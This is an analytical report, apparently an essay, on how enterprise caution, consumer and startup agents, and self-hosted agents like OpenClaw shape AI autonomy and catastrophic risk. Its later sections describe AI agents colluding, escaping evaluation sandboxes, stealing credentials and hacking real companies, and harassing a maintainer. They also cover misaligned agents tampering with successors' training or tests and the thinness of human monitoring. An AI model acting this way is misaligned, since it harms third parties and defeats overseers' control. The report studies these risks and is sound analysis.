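Meta best supports the view that developers can avoid the limits of enterprise caution by selling to consumers. It has almost no business AI revenue to lose, and its Muse agent, which shops, manages calendars and checks email, has attracted millions of users. British financial firms, by contrast, mostly keep agents away from payments. But Muse users who approve each purchase are limiting the agent's autonomy in much the same way as bank employees who approve each payment.

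Consumer agents don't yet earn enough to replace large amounts of revenue from businesses. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most users and take a small fee from transactions. Zuckerberg expects it to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Those apps brought in about $18 per daily user in the third quarter. If Meta's fee were 2%, the average Muse user would have to spend nearly $900 a quarter through the agent to match that. Ten million users spending that much would supply about 0.3% of Meta's revenue.

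The market could become much larger. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that agents would handle between $190 billion and $385 billion of American online shopping in 2030. At the same assumed fee, the higher figure would give all developers combined $1.9 billion a quarter. That is less than half the $4.25 billion that regulated buyers' caution costs Anthropic in the earlier example. Subscriptions or advertising could add more, but shopping fees alone are unlikely to end a developer's dependence on business customers.

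### Whether consumers are cautious themselves

The reported reasons for ChatGPT Agent's decline were mainly about usefulness rather than distrust. In Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 31 people tried two commercial agents. They were generally impressed, but the agents often didn't work the way they expected. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also says that a poor experience keeps most customers from buying through outside agents, though he has an interest in saying so.

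Muse's users seem willing to delegate fairly large purchases. The average order by an agent in Black Friday week was $229, compared with about $100 for a direct purchase. These users are early adopters, who are probably less cautious than most people, and they may not bother to use an agent for a $10 item, which would raise the average. A National Retail Federation survey found that about half of holiday shoppers planned to use AI in some way, but that would include asking a chatbot for gift ideas.

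A more revealing measure would be how many users turn off purchase approval when a product lets them. Claude Code's users turned off approval more often as they gained experience. Shoppers might do the same, though they would be risking their own money. A bank's managers are responsible for other people's money and answer to a regulator, so they may stay cautious longer even if the agent works equally well for both.

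### What consumer agents contribute to other agents

The record of a completed purchase can be useful training data because it shows what the user wanted, what the agent saw and did, and whether the user accepted the result. When the user refuses to approve a purchase, the record is especially valuable because it marks a mistake. Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, but this doesn't settle whether Meta may train models on them. How much such records have improved any model is unknown.

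Consumer agents would probably help developers most with office work, which also involves forms, calendars and unfamiliar websites. They would help less with research automation, where agents mainly write code and run experiments. Developers can also train agents to use computers in simulated environments, without waiting for consumers to shop with them.

Consumer agents can also bring in money for other developers. When Comet runs on Claude, Perplexity pays Anthropic based on usage, and Anthropic can spend that revenue on research. But the processing can be expensive. Comet produced more than 100,000 tokens per task in the *CAP* test, which would cost about $2.50 at Claude Opus 5's output price. A developer that charged a 2% fee on a $229 order would receive $4.58 and spend more than half of it on that much output alone.

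## Startups selling fully autonomous agents

A small business can often buy an agent as casually as a consumer can. Many startups sell agents as replacements for staff, including salespeople, support workers, recruiters, marketers, bookkeepers and programmers, often with bold claims about autonomy. In a 2024 press release, AAP's *11x Raises a $50 Million Series B Led by Andreessen Horowitz*, the startup 11x called its sales agent Alice 2.0 "fully autonomous" and said the original Alice got three times the response rate of human salespeople. Artisan's Ava and Cognition's Devin, which are better documented, both did less alone at first than their marketing implied. Their makers say both have since become more autonomous.

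### Ava, the sales agent

Artisan spent $2 million on billboards in San Francisco and New York that read "Stop hiring humans". Its agent, Ava, does much of the work of a business development representative, a junior salesperson who contacts strangers and tries to arrange meetings for senior colleagues. Artisan has only about 50 employees but wants to build agents for many other jobs and industries, according to the startup investor Y Combinator.

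The first version of Ava found prospects and emailed them. People, presumably the customer's own staff, still reviewed every reply, booked every meeting and managed the campaigns, as Artisan's chief executive acknowledges (Carmichael-Jack (2026), in *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise*). Ava 2.0, launched in May 2026, can answer objections and book meetings on a salesperson's calendar without human involvement, though customers can require approval at any stage. SaaStr, which runs conferences for software companies, reports that Artisan was planning a "full self-driving" mode and ultimately wants to remove the customer from the workflow.

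Artisan's sales agent, Ava, still doesn't make cold calls. It queues them for human salespeople and suggests what to say. Carmichael-Jack (2026) writes in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* that the ads had no room for this exception. Artisan retired the slogan in August 2026 and set out to hire its first human business development representative.

Evidence of how well Ava works comes mostly from people with a stake in it. SaaStr, a customer, sent 7,000 emails with the first version over six weeks and got positive responses to about 250 (3.6%). Carmichael-Jack told SaaStr's audience that another customer, the meal-delivery company CookUnity, had "terrible" results for two months before its cost per meeting fell below $50. Independent tests would be more useful, but Artisan's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to benchmark or audit the service for anyone else without the company's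 consent.

### Devin, the software engineer

Cognition launched Devin in 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Devin works in the same kind of loop as other coding agents, on its own virtual machine. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the software that the customer can merge or reject. Customers can also have events in other systems start Devin's work, so they don't have to open a chat for each task, according to Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026). A newer product, Devin Bots, looks after a whole area of a company's software.

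Cognition describes the customer's job as reviewing the finished pull request. But it also lets customers turn on automatic merging, so a person doesn't have to merge the code.

Many of Devin's early pull requests failed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compares five agents using closed pull requests in popular public Python projects up to November 2025. Devin had the lowest merge rate.

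| Agent | Closed pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

These rates don't rank the agents' abilities precisely. An agent that shows its work to the user before opening a pull request will have fewer rejections, because the user discards the bad attempts earlier. The agents also worked on different tasks in different projects. Still, project owners rejected more than three-fifths of Devin's proposed changes, so a customer who merged everything automatically would have accepted many changes that these owners didn't want. Across all five agents, merged changes were about as likely as merged human changes to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely.

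Devin has improved. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that it was the only one of five agents whose acceptance rate rose consistently, by 0.77% a week over 32 weeks. Amplifying, a firm that tracks coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, reports on its page *Devin* a merge rate of 70.4% between late August and mid-October 2026, up from the 60.3% it found for the previous eight weeks. The 70.4% covers public projects of every size, so it isn't comparable with the 38% for popular Python projects. Amplifying can't see companies' private code, and a merged change may still be wrong.

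Much of Devin's work happens in private code because many of Cognition's customers are large. On 3 December 2026, Cognition (2026) reported annualised revenue of more than $1.4 billion, nearly three times the figure in May, and a valuation of $78 billion. It named Goldman Sachs, the health insurer Elevance Health and the US Navy among its customers, and said that Citi had deployed Devin to 14,000 engineers. Cognition, which has perhaps gone further than any other startup in selling autonomous programmers, therefore depends partly on regulated buyers. This fits the earlier finding that banks buy coding agents freely, but it doesn't show how closely Citi's engineers check Devin's work.

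### Why small buyers restrict agents less

Amplifying's data suggest that people review Devin's work more often in important projects. In a sample of Devin's merged pull requests from August 2026, 51.6% of those in "significant" projects had a recorded review by a person, compared with 18.3% across all projects. Amplifying counts a project as significant if a company owns it or at least ten people have starred it. If both percentages come from the same 120 pull requests, people reviewed 16 of 31 in significant projects and 6 of the other 89.

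That is a small sample, and the person who gave Devin the task could have read the change and merged it without leaving a formal review. But half of the merged pull requests went in within 23 minutes, so in many cases that person can't have spent long reading the change. Small projects also include hobby projects, where a bug may hurt nobody.

Small firms have several reasons to check less. A ten-person software company usually has no regulator asking who approved a change, and its managers don't face the personal liability that British bank executives do. It may also have no purchasing department. Artisan gives new customers $300 of credit without asking for a card, and Devin has a free plan and a $20 monthly plan, so an employee could start using either agent on the day they sign up.

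Checking an agent's work can also cost more than the agent itself. Ava usually costs 30 to 60 cents for each prospect added to a campaign, according to SaaStr. If a founder's time is worth $60 an hour, spending two minutes checking the emails to one prospect costs $2, more than three times as much. Unless a bad email is likely to do real damage, the founder will probably check a few and send the rest unchecked.

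Contracts leave most of the risk with the buyer. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025), which covered customers who signed up through its website, provided the service "as is", with no promise that its output would be accurate or secure. The terms generally excluded claims for lost revenue, lost data and security breaches. Customers with custom agreements had separate terms, so a bank could negotiate for better protection.

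Such terms may do little to make small buyers more careful, even though these buyers will bear the losses, because few of them have a lawyer to read the contract and a startup can't lose more than it has. A bank has to compensate customers if its agent damages their accounts, but a startup whose agent does equivalent damage may close and leave its customers with the losses it can't cover. The terms also give the seller less reason to build in restrictions that the buyer hasn't asked for.

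### Laws that still apply

The clearest legal response to an exaggerated claim of autonomy is the case against Air AI. In a complaint filed in August 2025, the FTC (2025), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the company marketed a "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace human customer service representatives. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the agency alleged that Air AI deceptively claimed the tool could work autonomously and let buyers avoid hiring. Another law firm, Perkins Coie, counts this as the third case the agency had brought under the Trump administration over "AI washing", or unfounded claims about AI.

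The case concerned promises of large earnings and guaranteed refunds as well as claims about autonomy. The proposed settlement would ban Air AI from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment. According to the FTC, the company and its operators can't pay that much, so they would pay $50,000. Enforcement against a small seller can therefore fail to get customers their money back.

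Data protection law applies to buyers of agents as well as sellers. A company that uses Ava to email people in Europe needs a lawful basis for using their details and must tell them where it got those details. Artisan automates this notice, but its terms make the customer solely responsible for complying with the law. Although Artisan advertises an agent that runs sales outreach from end to end, the terms describe Artisan as a technology platform that does not direct or initiate the messages.

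The law sometimes limits the use of agents in ways the buyer would not have chosen. Artisan's terms allow AI-generated calls only to people who have expressly consented, which rules out cold calls. In recruitment, an employer is still responsible under discrimination law if an agent rejects applicants unfairly. European data protection law also restricts decisions made entirely by software when they significantly affect someone, so an employer there may need a person to make the final choice even if it would prefer to automate it.

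For most small firms, though, enforcement of these laws starts with a complaint. A bank's regulator can ask how an agent works before anything goes wrong, but no regulator routinely checks small sales agencies. People who receive a misleading email are also more likely to delete it than report it.

### Renting models from frontier developers

Startups like these generally don't train frontier models. Cognition's Devin for Terminal, a version of its agent that runs on a programmer's own computer, lets users choose frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, or Cognition's own SWE-1.6, according to Product Hunt's *Devin 1.2 by Congition*. Anthropic explicitly permits businesses to use its service in products for their own customers, so part of what a small firm pays for such a product can reach Anthropic, as it does when Perplexity's Comet runs on Claude.

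The amounts are small compared with what regulated buyers might be withholding. Cognition's annualised revenue of $1.4 billion is about $350 million a quarter. Even if Cognition passed all of that to Anthropic, it would be about 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and a twelfth of the $4.25 billion shortfall in the earlier example. The real payment must be much smaller, because Cognition has other costs and uses several suppliers. Some of the money also comes from Citi and Goldman Sachs, so it can't all count as a substitute for banks' spending. Cognition is only one startup, but a frontier developer would need many companies of its size as customers to stop depending on cautious ones.

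Frontier developers can also restrict what startups sell when the startups rent their models. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* warns that customers who use another company's model may have to follow that company's rules too. A developer could require a person to approve certain actions in every product built on its model. The rule would apply to thousands of small firms that no regulator supervises, and the developer could end a startup's access to the model for ignoring it.

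The startup could respond by switching models. Cognition works with several AI labs, according to The Decoder, and has its own model to fall back on. A rule that only one developer imposed might send its customers to a rival. Developers also earn more when agents do more work, so they have little commercial reason to insist on approvals that startups and their customers don't want.

### Risk from the products and from the example they set

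Ava is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It can reach email accounts, calendars and customer records, so its worst failures would probably be leaked data, fraud or a flood of misleading messages, which could ruin a small business. Startups' customers also can't buy the models that developers keep for themselves, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A malicious person who wanted a released model's abilities could usually get them directly from the developer.

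Devin is a harder case because it sometimes has more than modest access. It changes software at banks and in the US Navy, and about a fifth of its sessions involve security work. If an attacker took control of it, or if the underlying model made the same subtle mistake everywhere, similar flaws could appear in many organisations at once. The harm would depend on how those organisations reviewed its changes and on what the software controlled. Large buyers' caution helps protect their own systems, but not the developer's research.

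The market may have more influence through the expectations it creates. Artisan made human review of replies, previously required, optional in a single new version. If small firms prosper without that review, larger competitors may see their own approvals as a needless expense. Startups can also show developers what people will pay for. Cognition was promoting the idea of an AI software engineer in 2024, about a year before Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Code and Codex. But developers already wanted coding agents for their own work, so they probably needed little persuasion from startups to remove human checks.

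Large customers have influenced startups as well. When Artisan turned to enterprise buyers, it advertised security audits, access controls and approval gates, features that would help a product "pass procurement". These may limit autonomy only temporarily, since Artisan suggests that a sales team start with approvals on and give Ava, its agent, more freedom as results come in.

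## Open-source agents run by individuals

Unlike customers of Artisan or Cognition, someone who downloads a free agent and runs it at home has no contract with a company that can close their account. The best-known free agent is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that its owner messages through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, describes it as a kind of digital employee.

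Privacy is one attraction of self-hosting an agent. TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* points out that with services such as ChatGPT Work, a user's files and prompts pass through servers the user doesn't control. Hosting the agent at home solves only part of this problem if the agent uses a model hosted by someone else, because its prompts still go to whoever runs that model.

### The parts of a self-hosted agent

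Suppose the owner texts OpenClaw asking it to cancel a gym membership. A program called the gateway receives the message and gathers the chat history, any relevant instructions and a list of permitted tools, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). The gateway sends all of this to a language model. OpenClaw then works in the same loop as a coding agent. Software on the owner's computer carries out the model's commands, such as searching the owner's email for the contract.

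*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "heartbeat" that keeps OpenClaw working even when nobody has written to it, and a memory made of text files that the owner can read. The agent also needs login details for the owner's accounts, access to local files and, if the model is rented, a key that charges its use to the owner. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that OpenClaw can extend itself by changing its own code or installing "skills", which are often instructions and tools written by strangers.

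An open-source agent can run on a model that a developer rents out, such as Claude, or on one with public weights, which anyone can download. That choice largely determines whether the model's developer can stop the agent.

| Part of the agent | Who can cut it off, apart from the owner |
|---|---|
| Rented model | The developer, by closing the owner's account |
| Public-weight model | Nobody, if the owner runs a copy at home |
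| Loop and memory | Nobody on a home computer; the hosting company on a rented server |
| Skills | The registry can remove a skill, but installed copies remain |
| Email and other accounts | The company that provides each account |

Few people can run the best public-weight models at home. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American one, has 1.1 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would need 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most individuals who want a model of that size have to rent it from a hosting company, though they can switch companies if one refuses them.

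### From Auto-GPT to Moltbook

Auto-GPT, a free program released in 2023, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar loop. It attracted wide attention but often repeated itself or strayed from its goal. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. Roytburg reports that Steinberger built the prototype in an hour. If the loop was that easy to write, the main improvement since 2023 was probably in the models.

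On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where only agents were supposed to post. Agents visited about every four hours to read and comment, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Within 72 hours the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. That number is a poor measure of how many were active, since one person can register many accounts, and some people posed as agents to get in.

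### How many people run them

By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, making it the sixth most-starred project on the site, but people can star a project without installing it. *ASTELD* (2026) cites better evidence of use, a report of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet in late March. That count excludes installations hidden behind home routers and may include abandoned ones.

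Token counts measure use more directly. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents accounted for 76% of traffic in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). That share includes companies' agents as well as hobbyists'. In one snapshot of OpenRouter's rankings, which cover only apps that opt in to tracking, OpenClaw had used 488 billion tokens and Hermes Agent, a free rival from the New York lab Nous Research, 1.75 trillion. A decline in OpenClaw's popularity would therefore be weak evidence that individuals were losing interest in such agents.

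### Three incidents in 2026

In February, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted human contributors. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. It later posted an apology, and its owner eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh had no company to complain to, and he couldn't tell at first whether a person had ordered the attack.

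The same month, a computer science student named Jack Luo found that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on a dating site and was screening possible matches. He had told the agent to explore what it could do, but had not asked for a dating profile. He said the profile didn't represent him accurately. The harm was small, but it came from an ordinary, vague instruction rather than an attack.

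Moltbook itself caused a third incident by leaving a database exposed. Until the site fixed the problem, anyone could take control of any agent on it. This was more dangerous than on an ordinary forum because an agent may have the credentials for its owner's email. Skills create a similar risk. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a case of criminals using OpenClaw skills to spread malware that steals data from Macs.

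### What can reach these agents

A bank's refusal to use OpenClaw doesn't stop individuals from running it. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted its use at banks and state agencies, which is about the strongest form of enterprise caution. Yet the project's stars rose from 247,000 at the start of that month to more than 360,000 in May, and its October release notes, *v2026.10.1* (2026), show that it was still adding features. The foundation that now looks after OpenClaw has no sales to lose. Amplifying notes that the software is free and that users pay only their model provider.

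Contracts also do little to constrain these agents. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, and it offers no warranty that a dissatisfied user could enforce. In January, Anthropic's trademark complaints forced Steinberger to drop the name Clawdbot, but because the code was already public, development continued under a new name.

Model providers have the most power over these agents. Anthropic's usage rules apply to hobbyists as well as banks, and the company can close an account when it detects misuse. But the owner can then connect the agent to another model. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* describes a similar agent that works with more than 70 providers.

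Hosting companies can shut down a server after a complaint. Hermes Agent can run on a $5 rented server, according to Amplifying's *Hermes Agent*, so at least some owners depend on a hosting company. But a host sees less of what the agent is doing than the model provider does, and it has no control over a computer in someone's home.

The project's maintainers can affect many owners at once by changing the default settings. In January, one of them warned that OpenClaw was too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, changed the installation process and browser interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). It made setup easier for those people but still left the sandbox, which keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the computer, off by default. Safer defaults would protect owners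 who leave the settings alone, but they wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to remove them.

### The gap between public-weight and leading models

An owner who switches to a public-weight model escapes the leading developers' rules but gets a weaker agent. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in time by finding when a model on sale from a closed developer first matched the best public-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best public-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the gap was 177 days.

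Most other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months in early 2026. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so their lead meant they could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models could. Open-weight models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. However, Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every round of releases.

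The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may make some open-weight models look better than they are. In hacking, where the consequences of misuse are especially serious, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months.

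None of these comparisons includes developers' unreleased models. If Anthropic's best internal model is now six weeks ahead of its best released one, as Mythos Preview was, Raschka's 93-day gap becomes about four and a half months.

### Ideas and people moving between hobbyists and companies

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 to help with its products. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Sam Altman's promise that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI would keep supporting it. OpenAI launched its own personal agent, Dots, about seven months later, though it may well have done so without him.

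*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that companies often build commercial agents by imitating open-source projects such as OpenClaw or starting from their code. OpenClaw's skills, in turn, follow a format that Anthropic introduced.

Some businesses have wanted to ban OpenClaw and sell it at the same time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared it to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing an OpenClaw-based product internally. Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it in China. The owner of AI.com advertised a secure, easy version during the Super Bowl, although Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a name so far. Repackaging makes an agent subject to procurement again, because buyers can ask the vendor for security tests and approval settings, but the original remains available to everyone else.

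Frontier developers can get ideas about autonomy from these projects without depending on cautious customers. OpenAI could see what people did with OpenClaw, a nearly unrestricted agent, without first persuading an enterprise to try one. But this evidence concerns products rather than developers' internal use of agents. OpenAI's researchers were already using coding agents heavily, and nothing suggests that they needed OpenClaw's example.

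### Many weaker agents and a few stronger ones

Large numbers of installations make accidents likely. If a serious fault struck one installation in a million on any given day, it would occur about once every two days among 500,000 installations. Faults can also spread, because many owners run the same software and install the same skills. *ASTELD* cites a finding that attackers could directly take over more than 15,000 of the exposed installations. But if one agent can't carry out a catastrophic attack, half a million copies of it can't either, unless they can do more together than one can alone.

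Hobbyists may also run their agents less than the number of installations suggests. If each of those 500,000 installations ran for ten minutes a day, they would produce about 10,400 agent-workdays a day. Anthropic's agents were producing about 90,000 a day in August, with stronger models and access to the systems that build the next ones. However, Anthropic monitors its agents, while many individuals' agents run with nobody watching them.

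The strongest reason to worry about uncontrolled deployments is deliberate misuse of public-weight models. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but did not work on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own models are safer, but the US government's AI testing centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and rated its hacking abilities the highest of any public-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions in separate tests, so even a well-meaning owner might have trouble controlling it.

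Defenders can use the same model to find flaws in their own systems. Nathan Lambert reconsidered his view of the dangers of open models after critical software flaws became known in quick succession in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he writes that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise, but he saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

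The capability gap gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five months before its researchers described GLM-5.3 as a comparable threat, and in the meantime trusted organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A bank can use that time to repair its own software, but refusing to buy autonomous agents does not lengthen it.

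## Where catastrophic risk arises

A bank's caution can lower catastrophic risk only if it affects the places where a catastrophe could begin. Some researchers think the main danger lies inside frontier developers, before a model goes on sale. Others worry more about criminals, open-weight models or the combined effect of agents across the economy.

### The case that internal use is the main source

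METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares pre-release safety tests for AI models with crash tests for cars. Crash tests make sense because a car mainly endangers the people who use it. A powerful AI model can harm the public without ever being released, so METR thinks developers should follow the example of dangerous-pathogen labs, which need strong security long before anyone uses their results.

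Apollo Research argues that dangerous new abilities appear first inside the developer, because developers run their strongest models in-house first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Internal models also get access that customers' models lack. Kwon and Casper describe set-ups in which one AI system decides which others to call on, with little human oversight. They add that an employee with the right permissions could turn such a system towards harmful goals, deliberately or through careless instructions.

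Outsiders see little of this. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before starting their trials. METR's visit to Anthropic gave outsiders a better view, but only because the company agreed to it.

The most distinctive part of the argument is what Pistillo and colleagues call the "misalignment cycle". An agent that helps to build its successor might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. It could alter the training data so that the successor shares those goals, or tamper with the tests that would reveal them. The developer would then give the successor more work and wider access because it was more capable, and the problem would be harder to find in each generation. An insurer's claims agent could do a lot of damage, but it couldn't pass its goals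 on to the next model in this way.

Anthropic uses a similar threat model in its risk reporting. It considers whether a model with powerful access could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research.

The cycle continues only if the developer keeps missing the problem, and Pistillo and colleagues give several reasons why it might. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. People also review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that pace, reviewers would need nearly two years to get through 5,000 flags from a single incident, though they would presumably work faster in an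 emergency. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

Theft of model weights is a separate danger. A developer can end misuse of a product by withdrawing it, but METR notes that someone can steal the weights for as long as they exist. Running fewer internal agents would therefore do little to prevent theft unless the developer also trained fewer dangerous models or guarded them better.

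Power could become concentrated even without a misaligned model. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company gains power unseen and could end up disrupting democratic institutions. METR adds that a few employees could decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. This scenario depends on one company getting far ahead of its rivals and hiding how far, so it becomes less likely if several developers keep pace with each other.

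The available tests don't show that any of this is happening. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that autonomous misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low, though not negligible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. Both results concern older models, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

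The case that internal use is a serious danger is stronger than the case that it is the largest one. Stix and colleagues deliberately limited their report to loss of control and concentration of power, so it can't show that those two threats outweigh the many others they left out.

### Dangers outside the developers

A terrorist who wants to make a biological weapon does not need a developer's internal agents if a product on sale can help. According to Bowman and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy came into force mainly to address dangerous misuse by people. In May 2025, the company added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

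NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. This gives some reason for concern, although such help is far from enough to produce a working weapon. But a pathogen can spread by itself, so one success among thousands of failed attempts could cause a catastrophe.

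Criminals are already using agents for cyberattacks. In September 2026 Google reported that a suspected criminal had used a group of agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). The attacker had built the system around an AI coding chatbot. The large-scale theft was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it had real victims, while sabotage of a successor model is still hypothetical.

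Public-weight models make misuse harder to stop because no company can withdraw them. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon be about as capable as its own hacking agents, and the tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that this is realistic.

Lewis Hammond and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that agents that are safe individually can cause harm when they interact, by failing to coordinate, fighting or colluding. For instance, if hundreds of funds used trading agents built on the same model, the agents might all sell at once and cause a crash. Enterprise caution bears directly on this danger, since a bank that doesn't let agents trade can't contribute to a crash in this way.

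Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A state that collected most of its taxes from automated companies could ignore its workers without losing much revenue. This can happen even if every model obeys its instructions, as each employer chooses the cheaper option. Human approval at banks might slow the process a little, but employees who approve whatever the agent suggests have little influence even though they still have jobs.

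Much of the disagreement is about whether the number of people with access matters more than how early and how deep the access is. If a developer uses a model in-house for six weeks and then sells it for a year, far more people outside the company have far longer to find a harmful use for it, which supports the view that misuse is the larger danger. But those six weeks come before anyone outside has prepared for the model, and only the developer's own agents can alter its successor. METR accepts part of each position. It thinks testing before release is probably necessary to prevent outsiders from misusing models but does nothing about what happens earlier.

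### The incidents of 2026

Evidence about agents escaping people's control emerged in summer 2026. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work without access to the internet or other agents, and with fewer safeguards than customers' versions have. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

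The agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched other companies' systems for the answers. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board in the week from 7 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The attack didn't raise most agents' scores, because they already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the program would also check their method.

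Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. It paused some training and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. When a monitor raises a severe alert, OpenAI staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

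OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises, built by the testing company Irregular, in which Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional organisation. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

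The harm varied across the three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

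Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. METR agreed to investigate all four.

Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during one of Irregular's tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google contacted the companies, and Irregular changed its testing procedures. Meta also disclosed that its AI had hacked another company during a test that, like Anthropic's, was accidentally connected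 to the internet.

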